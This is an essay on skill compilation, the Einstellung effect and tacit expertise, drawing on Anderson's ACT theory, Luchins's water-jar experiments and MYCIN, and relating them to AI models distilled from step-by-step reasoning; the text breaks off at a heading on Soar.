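# Einstellung, Skill Compilation and Tacit Expertise as Precedents for Distilled Reasoning in AI

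## What does it mean for a procedure to outlive its reasons?

Skill compilation is the process by which a method that someone first worked through step by step becomes automatic. A learner driver thinks through each gear change, but a year later she can change gear while holding a conversation. The process makes action faster, but it can also leave people with methods that no longer fit or that they cannot explain. Psychologists call the tendency of a familiar method to block a better one *Einstellung*, or mental set, and they call knowledge tacit when a person uses it but cannot fully put it into words. Similar questions now arise about AI systems, because developers train some models to give immediate answers that were once produced by slow, written-out reasoning.

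Suppose you are calling a friend for the first time. You look up her number, hold it in mind and press the keys one by one, keeping track of which digit comes next. After some months of calls, you dial the whole sequence automatically, and if someone asks you for the number, you may have to pretend to dial it to find out. The example comes from *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1981), in which the psychologist John Anderson reports that he knew certain numbers as procedures for dialing and not as facts. The idea that practice combines many mental steps into one is older, and Anderson traces it back at least to a 1908 analysis of how people learn to type.

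*Deliberation* is working out what to do step by step, from facts and goals that you hold in mind or have written down. On the first call, that meant reading the number and keeping your place in it. The *rationale* of a procedure is the facts and goals that made it the right one to adopt. For the dialing sequence, these are that Mary's phone has that number and that you want to talk to her. A *compiled procedure* is a way of acting that someone once derived by deliberation and that now runs without it. (The word comes from computing, where a compiler translates a program in advance so that the machine doesn't have to interpret it on every run.) The number in your address book, or in your memory on the first day, is *declarative knowledge*, which consists of facts you can state and inspect. Your later ability to dial without deliberating is *procedural knowledge*, which shows in performance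 and which you may not be able to state.

You can keep dialing the same number out of habit after either part of the rationale has changed. Mary may get a new number, or you may no longer have anything to say to her.

### What compilation buys

Compilation is usually beneficial. Declarative knowledge is flexible, since a person can use one fact in many ways and drop it on finding it false. Anderson imagines a gullible child who is told that whatever you want has already happened. If the child stores this as a fact, they will soon run into contradictions and realize it is a lie. If it directly changed how the child acts, the child would treat every goal as already met and never try to do anything. But facts are slow to use. A person has to retrieve and interpret them in small steps, and they take up room in working memory, the limited store for what one is currently thinking about. Anderson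 watched geometry students lose an intermediate result, work it out again, and lose it again.

In *Skill Acquisition*, Anderson (1985) reports how much students of the programming language LISP improved between their first function definition, which most of them apparently wrote by copying the pattern of an example, and a second, slightly harder one. After this single round of practice, the median number of errors in the basic layout fell from two to none, and the median time for typing it fell from 237 seconds to 96. In specifying the function's input, they went from three errors to none and from 96 seconds to 26. Anderson attributes the improvement to compilation, although a student who simply remembered the last solution as a fact would presumably have sped up too. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe learners who, with longer practice, develop general rules and no longer go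 back to the example they started from.

Compilation should also reduce slips. In Anderson's theory, a person who has the right procedure still slips when they lose information it needs from working memory, and a compiled procedure requires them to hold less information there.

Someone following written instructions that include pulling a lever can stop at that step and ask whether pulling it would do any harm today. Once the whole sequence runs as a unit, many such checks no longer happen. Anderson thought that the slowness of the change gives people some protection, because a learner is still paying some attention when a necessary check first drops out. He cited the folk wisdom that in skills such as flying, most errors come from people in the middle of learning, who have lost the novice's caution but not yet gained the expert's skill. Even Einstellung looked to him like a side effect of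 something useful. In Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments, people who had practiced one way of measuring out water kept using it when a simpler way would do, but outside the laboratory a sequence that has just worked several times will usually work again.

### Three separate failures

Saying that a procedure has "outlived its reasons" can mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

It can mean that the procedure no longer includes a check on the conditions that made it right. For example, a commuter turns off the main road every morning to avoid a level crossing where the barrier stays down for ten minutes. After a bridge replaces the crossing, she keeps taking the detour. She can still explain why she started taking it, and she still wants to be at work by nine, but she doesn't look at the road ahead before she turns.

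It can mean that the person who uses the procedure can no longer say why they use it. Decades ago, a carpenter worked out which woods split unless he drills a narrow hole before driving the screw. He still looks at every board, drills the ones that need it, and wants furniture that holds together. But if asked why he drilled one board and not another, he can only say that this is how you do it.

It can also mean that the procedure continues after its goal is gone. A father turns on the porch light whenever it is dark and his daughter's car is not in the drive, so that she can find the lock when she comes home. She moved abroad in the spring. He still checks whether it is dark and the drive is empty, and then switches on the light, although he can explain exactly how the custom began.

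These people are invented, but one coherent case of each failure is enough to show that none requires the others. The psychologist Agnes Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, applies the same logic to automatic processes. "Automatic" can mean that a process is fast, that it takes little attention, that the person is unaware of it, or that the person does not control it. Many theorists assumed that these features occur together. A single case of one feature without another is enough to refute the claim that the first requires the second, and Moors finds enough such evidence to reject the assumption and ask authors to specify which feature they mean. She counts a process as uncontrolled if, for example, the person's goal of carrying it out did not cause it. That is close to the porch light but not the same, since breathing mostly runs without any such goal and is useful every minute.

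Anderson's account of compilation gives a reason to distinguish the father's mistake from the commuter's, even though his notation seems to treat a goal as just one more condition. He writes skills as production rules, IF-THEN rules that act when their conditions match the situation, and his finished rule for the phone call begins "IF the goal is to dial Mary's number." Practice has removed the step of looking up the digits but kept the goal. Compilation as he describes it could therefore well make you dial a number that Mary gave up last year, but it would not by itself make you dial when you had no intention of calling her. The rule keeps only the immediate goal, so you could still dial without noticing that you no longer need to ask Mary anything. If people do persist in acts whose goal has gone, that needs separate evidence and probably a separate explanation.

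Loss of the ability to say something is easier to find in the laboratory, but also easier to misinterpret. *The Facilitation of Cognitive Procedures* describes an experiment in which people sorted examples into categories with the category labels in front of them. Later they compared new examples from those categories faster and more accurately than examples from categories they had not practiced, even when they could not recall the label. A label is not a rationale, so the result applies to the carpenter only by analogy.

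Typing does not seem to be another case of a procedure outliving its reasons. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) reports that psychologists there and at Kobe University tested 100 people who typed an average of 72 words a minute with 94 percent accuracy. Given 80 seconds to fill in a blank keyboard, they placed only about 15 letters correctly. To test whether typists had once known the layout and forgotten it, the researchers had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places. As soon as they were reasonably good at it, they too filled in a blank keyboard and placed about 17 letters correctly. The researchers concluded that typists never memorize the positions, even at the beginning. If so, this kind of typing is procedural knowledge but not a compiled procedure, because nobody derived it from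 a stated layout, and being unable to state something does not necessarily mean having lost it.

### Distilled models

Distillation means training a model to reproduce the outputs of another model or of a slower process. In the version closest to human practice, a language model first writes a chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning before its answer. Developers then train a model to produce such answers without writing the reasoning.

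AI researchers already often compare AI systems with people. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020) uses psychologists' distinction between quick, intuitive System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2, and notes that System 1 can eventually handle some problems that people at first need System 2 to solve. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) classifies AI models the same way, by whether they respond directly or reason explicitly first. Before large language models, mainstream AI systems responded directly. Like the typists, those systems had no written-out reasoning to lose. A distilled model also responds directly, but the answers it learned originally came from explicit reasoning. One can therefore ask whether its answers are still right in situations where that reasoning would have reached a new conclusion.

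The resemblance only justifies looking at the human evidence. You looked up Mary's number yourself before you could dial it from habit, but a distilled model may never have done the reasoning whose results it learned. In some ways it is more like a pupil who receives a rule from a teacher.

### When a missing reason needs no repair

MYCIN, an AI program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, advised physicians on treating infections using if-then rules supplied by medical experts. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, which was difficult because the program contained no justification for them. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled knowing what every word of the tetracycline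 rule meant but having no idea why it was correct. The rule exists because tetracycline settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

MYCIN nevertheless performed well in several formal evaluations, and physicians were not much better than the program at justifying their rules. When Clancey and his colleagues asked them about rules they believed and followed, they very often could give no justification, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reporting steps they had gone through. Clancey attributes this to the intermediate steps generally staying the same from one patient to the next. Tetracycline acts on growing bone in the same way in each case, so a physician who skips that step ordinarily loses nothing, and the same argument would apply to the carpenter.

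People can reach the right conclusion for a wrong reason, or without being able to give a reason at all. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but the sign is as useful as ever.

The argument fails when a step that is usually constant changes. Tetracycline will not kill a child and the infection might, so a physician who knows the rule is meant to protect teeth also knows when to break it. Clancey's other example is an outbreak of coccidioides meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the disease by traveling to the San Joaquin Valley, but this time freak winds had carried the organism to them. MYCIN's rules did not cover such cases. A physician who understood how the infection reaches the body could see how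 the winds explained the outbreak.

Clancey came to see a drawback in putting the reasons back everywhere. Suppose a general rule of thumb for questioning patients is replaced with the circumstances that justify it, such as being in a hurry and asking about a finding that is rarely present. The program then has to establish all of those circumstances before it can act, and it will fail to apply the rule in some situations where the rule would have helped. Whether the extra checking is worth it depends on how often the omitted steps change, and in the case of tetracycline and young children they hardly ever do.

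## Why do people stick to a practiced method when a simpler one works?

Luchins designed his water-jar task so that a method works several times in a row and then stops being the best one. Participants, usually working on paper, must measure out a given quantity using three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and unlimited water.

In Luchins's first problem after a warm-up example, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. You fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The next four problems have different numbers, but again only B − A − 2C solves them. These five are the *set problems*. The next problem, a *critical problem*, has jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20. The long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but you could also fill A and pour off C once. A second critical problem follows, and then an *extinction problem* with jars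 of 28, 76 and 3 and a goal of 25. Here the long method gives 42, and only A − C works. Two more critical problems test whether people who have found the short method keep using it.

*Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, summarizes the results Luchins reported in 1942 and, with Edith Luchins, in 1959. After five set problems, over 80 percent of participants missed the short method on the critical problems, and 64 percent then failed the extinction problem. In a control group that started with the critical problems, only 5 percent failed it. One member of Luchins's thesis committee refused to believe the effect was so large. In *On Being Wertheimer's Student*, Luchins recalls testing one of that professor's own large classes and asking for a show of hands. Most of the students had used the roundabout method. The professor was amazed but still insisted that there must be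 an uncontrolled variable.

Someone who uses the long method on a critical problem gets the right answer, so they have no sign that a better way existed. The extinction problem is a harsher test because the old method gives the wrong answer. In both cases, the participant still wants the stated amount of water and can write down the formula they are using. They resemble the commuter who takes her detour without looking at the road ahead. The task has no counterpart to the father's porch light, where the goal no longer existed.

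### One set problem or forty

Luchins stated that the number of set problems, beyond the first, made no difference, but he never published systematic evidence for this. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested his claim in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*. They randomly assigned 81 undergraduates, none of whom had heard of the task, to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 set problems. Everyone then got two critical problems, followed by the extinction problem and two more critical problems. The students worked at their own pace on computers and were told to be as quick as they could while staying accurate.

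| Set problems given | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both critical problems before the extinction problem | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both critical problems afterwards | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

A single set problem cut use of the short method from 76 percent to 22 percent. Judging by the percentages, that group had only nine students, so the exact figure means little, but none of the groups with more practice used the short method much more often. One success is hardly enough to form a habit, and the students in the first group had simply worked out a method that solved one problem and tried it on the next.

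Crooks and McNeil conclude that Luchins was wrong and that flexibility declines steadily with practice. For the first two critical problems, though, he was not far off. Most of the drop comes with the first set problem, which leaves little room for a further fall, and the statistical trend that Crooks and McNeil report includes the students who had no set problems at all. The amount of practice makes its clearest difference later, when people have to get out of the set. Everyone who had solved five or ten set problems found the answer to the extinction problem. After forty, fewer than half did, and fewer than a third used the short method on both of the problems that followed. (The last row needs some caution. It implies that about 52 students used the short method on both final problems, whereas the paper's text gives 44.)

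Tiredness or boredom could explain some of this, since the students with forty set problems worked for up to half an hour longer. Crooks and McNeil acknowledge this, but note that these students were significantly faster on their fortieth problem than on their first. Crooks and McNeil also looked for signs that long practice might restore flexibility, because one theory holds that once a method becomes automatic, people have attention free to reflect again. Flexibility did not recover within forty problems, although forty may be too few.

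Crooks and McNeil's results also differ from Luchins's on a point they do not dwell on. After five set problems, 64 percent of Luchins's participants failed the extinction problem, while none of Crooks and McNeil's did. Sovansky and Ohlsson (2016), in *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set*, gave Luchins's original sequence to 67 students and got a result in between. Of the students with the lowest working-memory scores, 32 percent failed the extinction problem, compared with 41 percent of those with the highest. People clearly do fail it after a little practice, but the failure rate seems to depend a good deal on who takes the test and under what conditions.

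### Warnings, real water and haste

Luchins spent years trying to eliminate the effect. In the opening of a 1950 paper, which Psychology Software Tools reproduces with its computerized version of the task, he and Edith Luchins describe cases in which "the habit masters the individual" and admit that most of their countermeasures had done little. One of the better ones was a blunt warning. According to Crooks and McNeil, students whom Luchins told "Don't be blind" relied less on the practiced method, and they suspect that such a warning might help most after long practice. However, some of the schoolchildren who had to write the phrase on their papers thought it was just a few more words to remember.

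People may persist because the task looks like school arithmetic, where pupils are supposed to apply the method taught that day. In 1950 the Luchinses tried to weaken this persistence by replacing the numbers on paper with actual jars and a supply of fluid. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that the change did not have the hoped-for effect. The Luchinses thought that participants had brought their attitudes toward arithmetic, and toward problem solving in general, into the experiment. One early failure is weak evidence that handling the jars never helps, and the Luchinses offered their explanation after seeing the result.

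Haste makes the effect worse. In one of Luchins's speed tests, experimenters told 98 elementary-school children that the test was timed, that their principal would see the results, and that younger classes had been quicker. Some of the children cried. Only three of the 98 solved the extinction problem, compared with about four in ten children in calmer conditions. It is hard to say how much of this was due to lack of time and how much to fear, but other experiments that Shulman reviews help separate the two. The psychologist Milton Rokeach varied only the time between seeing a problem and writing down the solution, and the groups with the least time to reflect gave the most rigid answers. Robert Harris varied only the stress, using methods such as an abusive experimenter and an unsolvable problem. His stressed participants were no more likely than the others to use the long method on a critical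 problem, but they took longer to solve the extinction problem. Like extra practice in Crooks and McNeil's study, stress made it harder for people to get out of the set.

### Is it a mistake?

Shulman thought the task itself was flawed. Someone who knows the long method well can use it to solve a critical problem in a few seconds. Looking for the short method would probably take more time than using it would save. On this view, it is sensible for participants to keep using the long method.

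Binz and Schulz (2021), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung effect*, turned a similar idea into a mathematical model and tested it on data they had reconstructed from Luchins's thesis. Their model is *resource-rational*, meaning that it describes the best policy for someone with limited time and mental effort to spend. They assume that people prefer solutions that take little physical effort, avoid effortful thinking, and learn from earlier problems what kind of solution to expect. They report that the model reproduces all the effects in the thesis, including those of warnings and time pressure, but only when it includes all three assumptions.

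Models of this family usually have a simple core. Before looking closely at a problem, you have some probability p₀(m) of using method m, which you have learned from past problems. Each method also has a value U(m) on the problem in front of you. The probability that you end up using m is then

p(m) ∝ p₀(m) · exp(β · U(m)),

where β is larger the more time you have to think. With β at zero you simply do what you are used to. As β grows, the merits of the methods on the present problem count for more and habit for less.

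As an invented example with the jars, suppose that practice has left you 19 times as likely to use the long method as the short one, and that on a critical problem the short method is better by one unit because it involves less pouring. You will use the short method about one time in eight if β is 1, and almost nine times in ten if β is 5. Independent experiments support the general idea. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (Ortega and Stocker, 2016) found that people solving combinatorial puzzles gradually fell back on previously learned choice patterns as time limits got shorter. In a 99-person experiment on exploring uncertain options, *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* likewise found that people in a hurry repeated their past choices more often.

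This defense is convincing on critical problems, where the participant gets the right answer and loses at most a few seconds. Whether using the long method counts as an error depends partly on the instructions. Crooks and McNeil asked for speed and accuracy, which the long method can provide. *Mind the Trap*, a 2012 study of mindfulness and rigidity, asked for the simplest and shortest solution, and by that standard using the long method on a critical problem was an error.

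The extinction problem is harder for the defense to explain, because there the old method gives the wrong answer. The model can still fit the results if solving the problem is worth five units more than failing it and β is only 0.5. The same person then uses the short method on 8 percent of critical problems and solves 39 percent of extinction problems, which is not far from what Luchins found. But β has to be very low, as if the person had hardly any time to think. Crooks and McNeil set no time limit, and 95 percent of their students who had no set problems solved the extinction problem. More than half of the students who had forty set problems failed it, although it takes only one subtraction. If they were short of time, they were mostly imposing the shortage on themselves.

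They could also easily notice that something was wrong, since 42 is not 25. Sovansky and Ohlsson wrote a computer program that tries the remembered solution first and, if that fails, looks for steps that bring the amount closer to the goal. The program solved the extinction problem in all 20 of its runs, while around a third or more of the students it was meant to imitate failed to solve it. So a tendency to try the familiar method first cannot be the whole explanation.

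The old method also seems to distort the search for a new one. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes studies in which participants thought aloud while looking for an alternative and kept starting with the wrong jar. Eye-tracking suggests that people who never find the better method keep attending to the parts of the old one. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* suggests that such rigidity could still be rational, because people avoid the effort of switching from one way of representing a problem to another. That is plausible, but it stretches the word "rational." Reusing what has just worked usually works again, as Anderson noted, but a person who does so with jars of 28, 76 and 3 gets the wrong answer, and would have got the right one with less practice.

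Limited mental capacity alone does not explain the effect either. Across all of Sovansky and Ohlsson's students, those with better working memory used the short method somewhat less often (a correlation of −0.28). Sovansky and Ohlsson suggest that carrying a four-step formula from one problem to the next requires good working memory, and that people without it have to look at each problem afresh. A defender of the resource-rational account could reply that the long method takes little effort for people with good memories, so they have less reason to give it up.

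If people keep using a practiced method only because switching saves so little effort, they should switch when the practiced method takes much more work. Shulman tested something similar with rats. Ten hungry rats first learned to run up a short, straight path to food. He then used a harness to make each rat take a long zigzag path about fifty times. After he removed the harness, the rats still took the long path far more often than they had at the start, even though it required more running. This is evidence against small savings being the whole explanation, but it is not decisive, because fifty trips in a harness might have taught the rats that the short path was closed.

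### Minutes of practice and years of it

The water-jar task shows that a few minutes of practice can narrow what people try, but Bilalić and colleagues point out that solving a handful of introductory problems doesn't make anyone an expert. They tested chess players to find out whether a master's thousands of hours of practice make the narrowing worse or supply so many alternatives that it disappears.

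School arithmetic provides an example of a method practiced for years. In the equation 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __, the missing number is 9, but most American children aged 7 to 11 get problems like this wrong, typically by adding all the numbers (15) or all those before the equal sign (12). They have learned to read the sign as an instruction to work out a total. Chesney, McNeil and colleagues (2013), in *An eye for relations*, gave such equations to 64 students at a selective American university, and some made the same mistakes as the children, particularly under time pressure. Practice at addition cannot be the whole reason, because everyone adds numbers in daily life, yet earlier research by McNeil and others found that university students who had gone to elementary school in Asian countries did not fall back on those methods even when hurried. Teaching in those countries does not usually encourage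 students to read the equal sign this way.

Chesney and colleagues also tracked the students' eye movements. People comparing the two sides of an equation tend to look back and forth across the equal sign. This pattern was notably lacking when students used the childhood methods, but not when they made other kinds of mistakes. Given that they had reached that university, the students evidently knew how to read an equation properly. On those problems, the correct reading probably never came to mind, rather than being considered and rejected in favor of the old one.

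## How does practice turn reasoning into a procedure?

The university students who fell back on childhood arithmetic methods knew how to read an equation, so a theory of practice has to explain how an old procedure can take effect before better knowledge comes to mind. Anderson tried to explain this with a theory called ACT. He also built it as a computer simulation, which required him to specify each step.

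In ACT, a skill is a set of rules called productions, and one production fires at each step of thought. A production's conditions refer to the contents of working memory, including the current goal, and its actions change those contents or produce a movement. Often several productions match at once. If you want the plural of "man," a general rule for adding an *s* matches, and so does a special rule for saying "men." ACT then applies the more specific rule, the one that matches in only some of the situations where the other matches. If neither is more specific, the choice depends largely on strength, which a rule gains with each successful use.

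### From looking up a number to dialing it

Beginners have facts about a task but no productions made for it, so they interpret the facts with all-purpose productions. Two are enough for making a phone call:

- IF you want to dial a number and you know its first digit, THEN dial that digit.
- IF you want to dial a number, have just dialed one digit, and know which digit follows it, THEN dial the next one.

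*Composition* merges productions that fire in sequence. In general form, it takes the rules "IF A THEN B" and "IF C THEN D" and creates the rule

IF A and (C − B), THEN B and D,

where C − B means the conditions of the second rule that the first rule's action has not already met. When you dial, the first rule itself brings it about that you have just dialed a digit, so that condition drops out. The new rule is: IF you want to dial a number and you know its first two digits, THEN dial one and then the other.

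This rule works for any telephone number, but you still have to hold the number in mind. *Proceduralization* builds the remembered fact into the rule. Mary's number is 432-2815, so the rule becomes: IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 4, then 3. With more calls, both processes continue until a single rule does everything:

IF the goal is to dial Mary's number
THEN dial 432-2815.

Dialing a seven-digit number takes seven rule firings at first. If every call merged neighboring steps in pairs, the count would fall to four, then two, then one, so a single rule would dial the whole number after three calls. Anderson does not specify the rate, since a merger might happen only some of the time.

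He justifies deleting the lookup by treating facts in long-term memory as always true. If they are, looking them up only fills in the blanks in a rule, so a rule with the blanks already filled in does the same job. But if Mary changes her number, the finished rule still applies, because none of its conditions check whether the number is current.

Anderson also had to prevent ACT from merging unrelated productions. A child doing sums may hear footsteps in the aisle and infer that the teacher is coming. If ACT merged any productions that fired in succession, the child would learn a useless rule for adding digits while hearing footsteps, and the steps of addition would stay separate. He therefore proposed that ACT merge productions only when a goal links them.

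### Evidence that the steps disappear

Anderson followed a student through the exercises in a geometry textbook that had just introduced the side-angle-side postulate. It states that two triangles are congruent (the same shape and size) if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed the postulate, the student read parts of it aloud, paused repeatedly and went back to check the wording "one more time." He compared the sides and angles one by one, and two right angles puzzled him until he saw that they must be equal. After four more problems, two of which used the postulate, he named it "right off the top of my head," without reciting any of it.

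The student no longer recited the postulate, which Anderson takes as evidence that he no longer had to bring it into working memory. But the student also remarked that the answer had to be one of two postulates, presumably because that section of the book had introduced only two of that kind. Some of his speed may therefore have come from knowing which postulates the exercises were meant to practice.

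An experiment by Anderson and McKendree gives firmer evidence. Students worked out what pairs of LISP functions would return. One pair, for example, took everything but the first item of a list and then took the first item of what remained. Some pairs appeared three times as often as others, but each individual function appeared equally often, and the data were new each time. Over four days, the students took an average of 6.55 seconds on the frequent pairs and 8.61 seconds on the rare ones. They had evidently learned something about the pairs themselves, as composition predicts.

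The same students improved from 58 to 85 percent correct at working out what LISP expressions return. But when Anderson and McKendree asked them to write expressions that would return a given result, their scores hardly changed, from 71 to 74 percent. Both tasks use the same facts about the functions, but in ACT they need different productions, so practice at one shouldn't help much with the other. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, found a similar effect with rules that people could apply in either direction. After several days, participants were better at using the rules in the direction they had practiced. A compiled procedure can therefore be very good at its own task while the knowledge behind it stays nearly as hard to use for other tasks as it was before practice.

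People who stop writing down a step may still be doing it in their heads. In *The Effect of Einstellung on Compositional Processes*, Blessing and Dronek (2006) gave 26 undergraduates 96 problems in an artificial algebra. Half had to leave out an intermediate line from the beginning, and the other half only after 48 problems. At intervals, all of them judged whether one line followed from another, sometimes with a line missing in between. Students who had started skipping late took increasingly longer over the items with a missing line than over the other items. Blessing and Dronek conclude that these students were still working out the line they no longer wrote. They suggest that people who are already fluent at the separate steps gain too little from merging them. The sample is small for such conclusions, but the study is a reason not to assume that every shortened performance is a compiled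 one.

### How a practiced rule gets ahead of a simpler one

Luchins demonstrated Einstellung with geometry problems as well as water jars. In the practice problems, students had to prove that two angles were equal by first proving that two triangles were congruent. In the test problem, the two angles were vertical angles, which lie opposite each other where two straight lines cross and are always equal. The proof takes one line, but students who had practiced the longer method still tended to prove the triangles congruent first.

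In Anderson's analysis, the student begins with two productions that matter here:

- IF you want to prove two angles equal and they are vertical angles, THEN cite the rule for vertical angles.
- IF you want to prove two angles equal, THEN find triangles that contain them and prove the triangles congruent.

The vertical-angles rule matches in only some of the situations where the triangles rule matches, so it is more specific. It therefore takes precedence, and an unpracticed student finds the short proof. Practice then merges the triangles rule with the productions that follow it, and the composite takes on their conditions as well. It now matches when you want to prove two angles equal, they belong to two triangles, and the sides of those triangles match. These conditions fit many angles that aren't vertical and exclude many that are, so neither rule is now more specific than the other.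 The stronger rule then takes precedence, which is the composite because it has just succeeded on several problems in a row.

Anderson rejects strengthening without merging as an explanation of the effect because people come to prefer a particular sequence of steps. In the water-jar problems, they fix on B − A − 2C and miss simpler methods that also consist of subtractions.

Practice can make a system faster without causing Einstellung. Anderson credits Clayton Lewis's 1978 dissertation with the idea of *perfect composites*, merged rules that speed up a system without changing what it does. Such rules cannot make anyone miss a short proof. If a composite always kept the priority of its first rule, for example, the vertical-angles rule would still go first, and practice would only speed up the long proof on problems that needed it. ACT's composites are imperfect because merging changes which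 rule counts as more specific. If Anderson is right, people miss the short proof because of how they select among their rules, and a system could in principle compile its reasoning without developing Einstellung.

The derivation works best for critical problems, where both methods succeed. It does not by itself explain why people fail extinction problems, where the practiced sequence gives the wrong amount of water. People who fail these must also have either not checked the result or checked it and been unable to find another method.

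### How a check drops out

Anderson's lever example shows how a procedure can lose a check that its user once made. In ACT, a check for danger can be a separate production. Suppose a machine operator has the rule: IF you are about to pull the lever and someone's hand is in the machine, THEN stop. This rule takes precedence over the ordinary rule for pulling the lever whenever both match, because it is more specific. When an operator follows the instructions one step at a time, pulling the lever becomes the current goal, and the safety rule can then fire.

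Composition can remove the safety check in two ways, although Anderson does not spell them out. First, it merges only productions that have fired. If no hand was in the machine during practice, the safety rule never fired, so the composite includes nothing about hands. Second, composition removes intermediate goals that one production sets and the next satisfies. The operator still has the safety rule, but pulling the lever is no longer a separate goal that could trigger it.

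Anderson says that compilation is safe in general because it works only on sequences that have already succeeded while being checked against everything else the person knows. A page later, he warns about omitted tests. Both statements can be true because the sequence succeeded under the conditions of practice, which may not have included the case the omitted test was meant to catch.

The protection that Anderson saw in gradual compilation works only if the danger turns up while the person still sometimes goes through the separate steps. In an invented example where a hand is in the machine once in a thousand pulls and the change to the compiled procedure takes fifty pulls, the operator has about a 5 percent chance of meeting the danger in time. Gradual learning therefore protects best against common exceptions and does little about rare ones.

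Anderson also held that a faulty procedure is much harder to correct than a faulty fact. A person can disregard a fact, but a production acts directly, without the person thinking about it first. People also cannot edit their own productions the way a programmer can delete a bad line from a program.

One of Anderson's later experiments suggests that correction can still be quick. He and Singley taught people to use the text editor EMACS for two days, then moved them to "Perverse EMACS," in which the same functions were on different keys. Control-D, for example, had erased a letter and now moved the cursor down a line. The learners were slower than a group that stayed with ordinary EMACS, but the difference was significant only on the first day and had mostly disappeared by the second. When they returned to ordinary EMACS, they were about as fast as they had been before the switch. But a wrong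 key in a text editor produces a visibly wrong result at once, and people who prove a theorem the long way or take an unnecessary detour get no such signal.

To learn when not to use a rule, people may also need to be able to say how the exceptions differ. Anderson reports that in an experiment he ran with M. W. Lewis, people learned to restrict a problem-solving step to the right circumstances only if they could consciously formulate the restriction. Partly for this reason, he withdrew his earlier proposal that ACT narrows and widens its rules automatically. If the finding holds generally, someone who can no longer say what a procedure is for will find the procedure harder to correct.

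### The old rules are still there

The original rules remain after practice compiles new ones from them. Anderson makes this point about a memory experiment in which people hold a few letters in mind, say A, J and N, and decide whether a new letter is one of them. At first they use general rules that compare the new letter with the list. Practice adds specific rules, such as "IF the letter is A, THEN say yes." Both kinds then run at the same time, and whichever finishes first gives the answer.

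On this account, the practiced person can still deliberate, but the compiled answer usually arrives first. That fits the students' mistakes with the equations.

The facts that deliberation needs may fade sooner than its rules. In ACT-R, a later version of the theory, each remembered fact has an activation level that falls when the fact isn't used. Once a compiled rule handles every call to Mary, you dial without recalling her number, so your memory of it should fade. You would still have the general rule for dialing any number, but you would have to look up Mary's number again to use that rule to call her.

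### What went wrong with the theory, and the repair

Anderson eventually abandoned knowledge compilation. In *Production Compilation* (2003), Taatgen and Lee gave two reasons: the evidence for it was weak, and the simulations had too many opportunities to learn faulty rules, which made them loop endlessly or stop too early. ACT could also build larger and larger rules that did too much in one step.

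The replacement, which Taatgen and Anderson developed for ACT-R, is called *production compilation*. It performs composition and proceduralization as one operation under a strict limit, which is that no production may retrieve more than one fact from memory. To add three numbers, ACT-R starts with three rules:

1. IF you want to add three numbers, THEN try to recall the sum of the first two.
2. IF you have recalled that sum, THEN try to recall the sum of it and the third number.
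3. IF you have recalled this second sum, THEN give it as the answer.

The older theory could merge these into one rule that adds any three numbers in a single step, which people cannot do even after long practice. Production compilation can merge two rules only by replacing the act of recall between them with the fact that was recalled. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2 and 3. Merging the first two rules gives "IF you want to add 1, 2 and some third number, THEN try to recall the sum of 3 and that number." Merging this with the remaining rule gives "IF you want to add 1, 2 and 3, THEN the answer is 6." Since every merger makes a rule more specific, Taatgen and Lee expect people to form such rules only for cases that come up often. For example, you probably know 1 + 2 + 3 without working it out, but not 9 + 3 + 4.

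A rule for 1, 2 and 3 can do no harm when the numbers are 1, 2 and 4, because it doesn't match. But being specific about some features of a situation does not prevent a rule from leaving out others. Taatgen and Lee show this with a simplified game of air traffic control, in which ground conditions and wind speed determine how long a runway each type of plane needs. Suppose a player once landed a DC-10 on the short runway. Two general rules allow the player to use that experience: when you have to decide something, try to recall a similar case that went well, and when you have recalled one, do the same again. Merging them with the memory produces this rule:

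IF the next plane to bring down is a DC-10
THEN choose the short runway.

The rule leaves out the weather, although a DC-10 may use the short runway only in some conditions. Taatgen and Lee attribute the error to the strategy of relying on old experiences, not to an inherent weakness of production compilation. They are right about where the omission starts, since a player who remembered the earlier landing and copied it would also have ignored the weather. But compilation makes the omission harder to correct, because the compiled rule acts without recalling a case. A player who has to recall a case each time may think of a different one, perhaps from a day with similar weather.

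ACT-R has some ways to recover from a bad rule. It estimates how long each rule takes and how often it succeeds, and updates these estimates with experience. It usually chooses the rule with the best prospects, but the choice is slightly random, so it sometimes tries others. In the game, an illegal landing loses ten points, and a player who keeps losing points should soon stop trusting the DC-10 rule. In an earlier model, Taatgen had the program store illegal combinations of weather, plane and runway, and it later compiled rules for avoiding them. Both remedies depend on noticeable failures, so a method that always works but takes longer than necessary will keep its good record.

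The DC-10 rule is an illustration, not an experimental result. However, Taatgen and Lee tested a simulation of the game against data from 65 students over ten 10-minute sessions. The simulation started with instructions and general rules. The number of planes it landed increased much as the students' did (r² = 0.97), although it did better than them at first. This supports Taatgen and Lee's account of how people speed up. The simulation did not learn from its past landings, so the comparison cannot show whether people drop conditions as the example describes.

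### Soar

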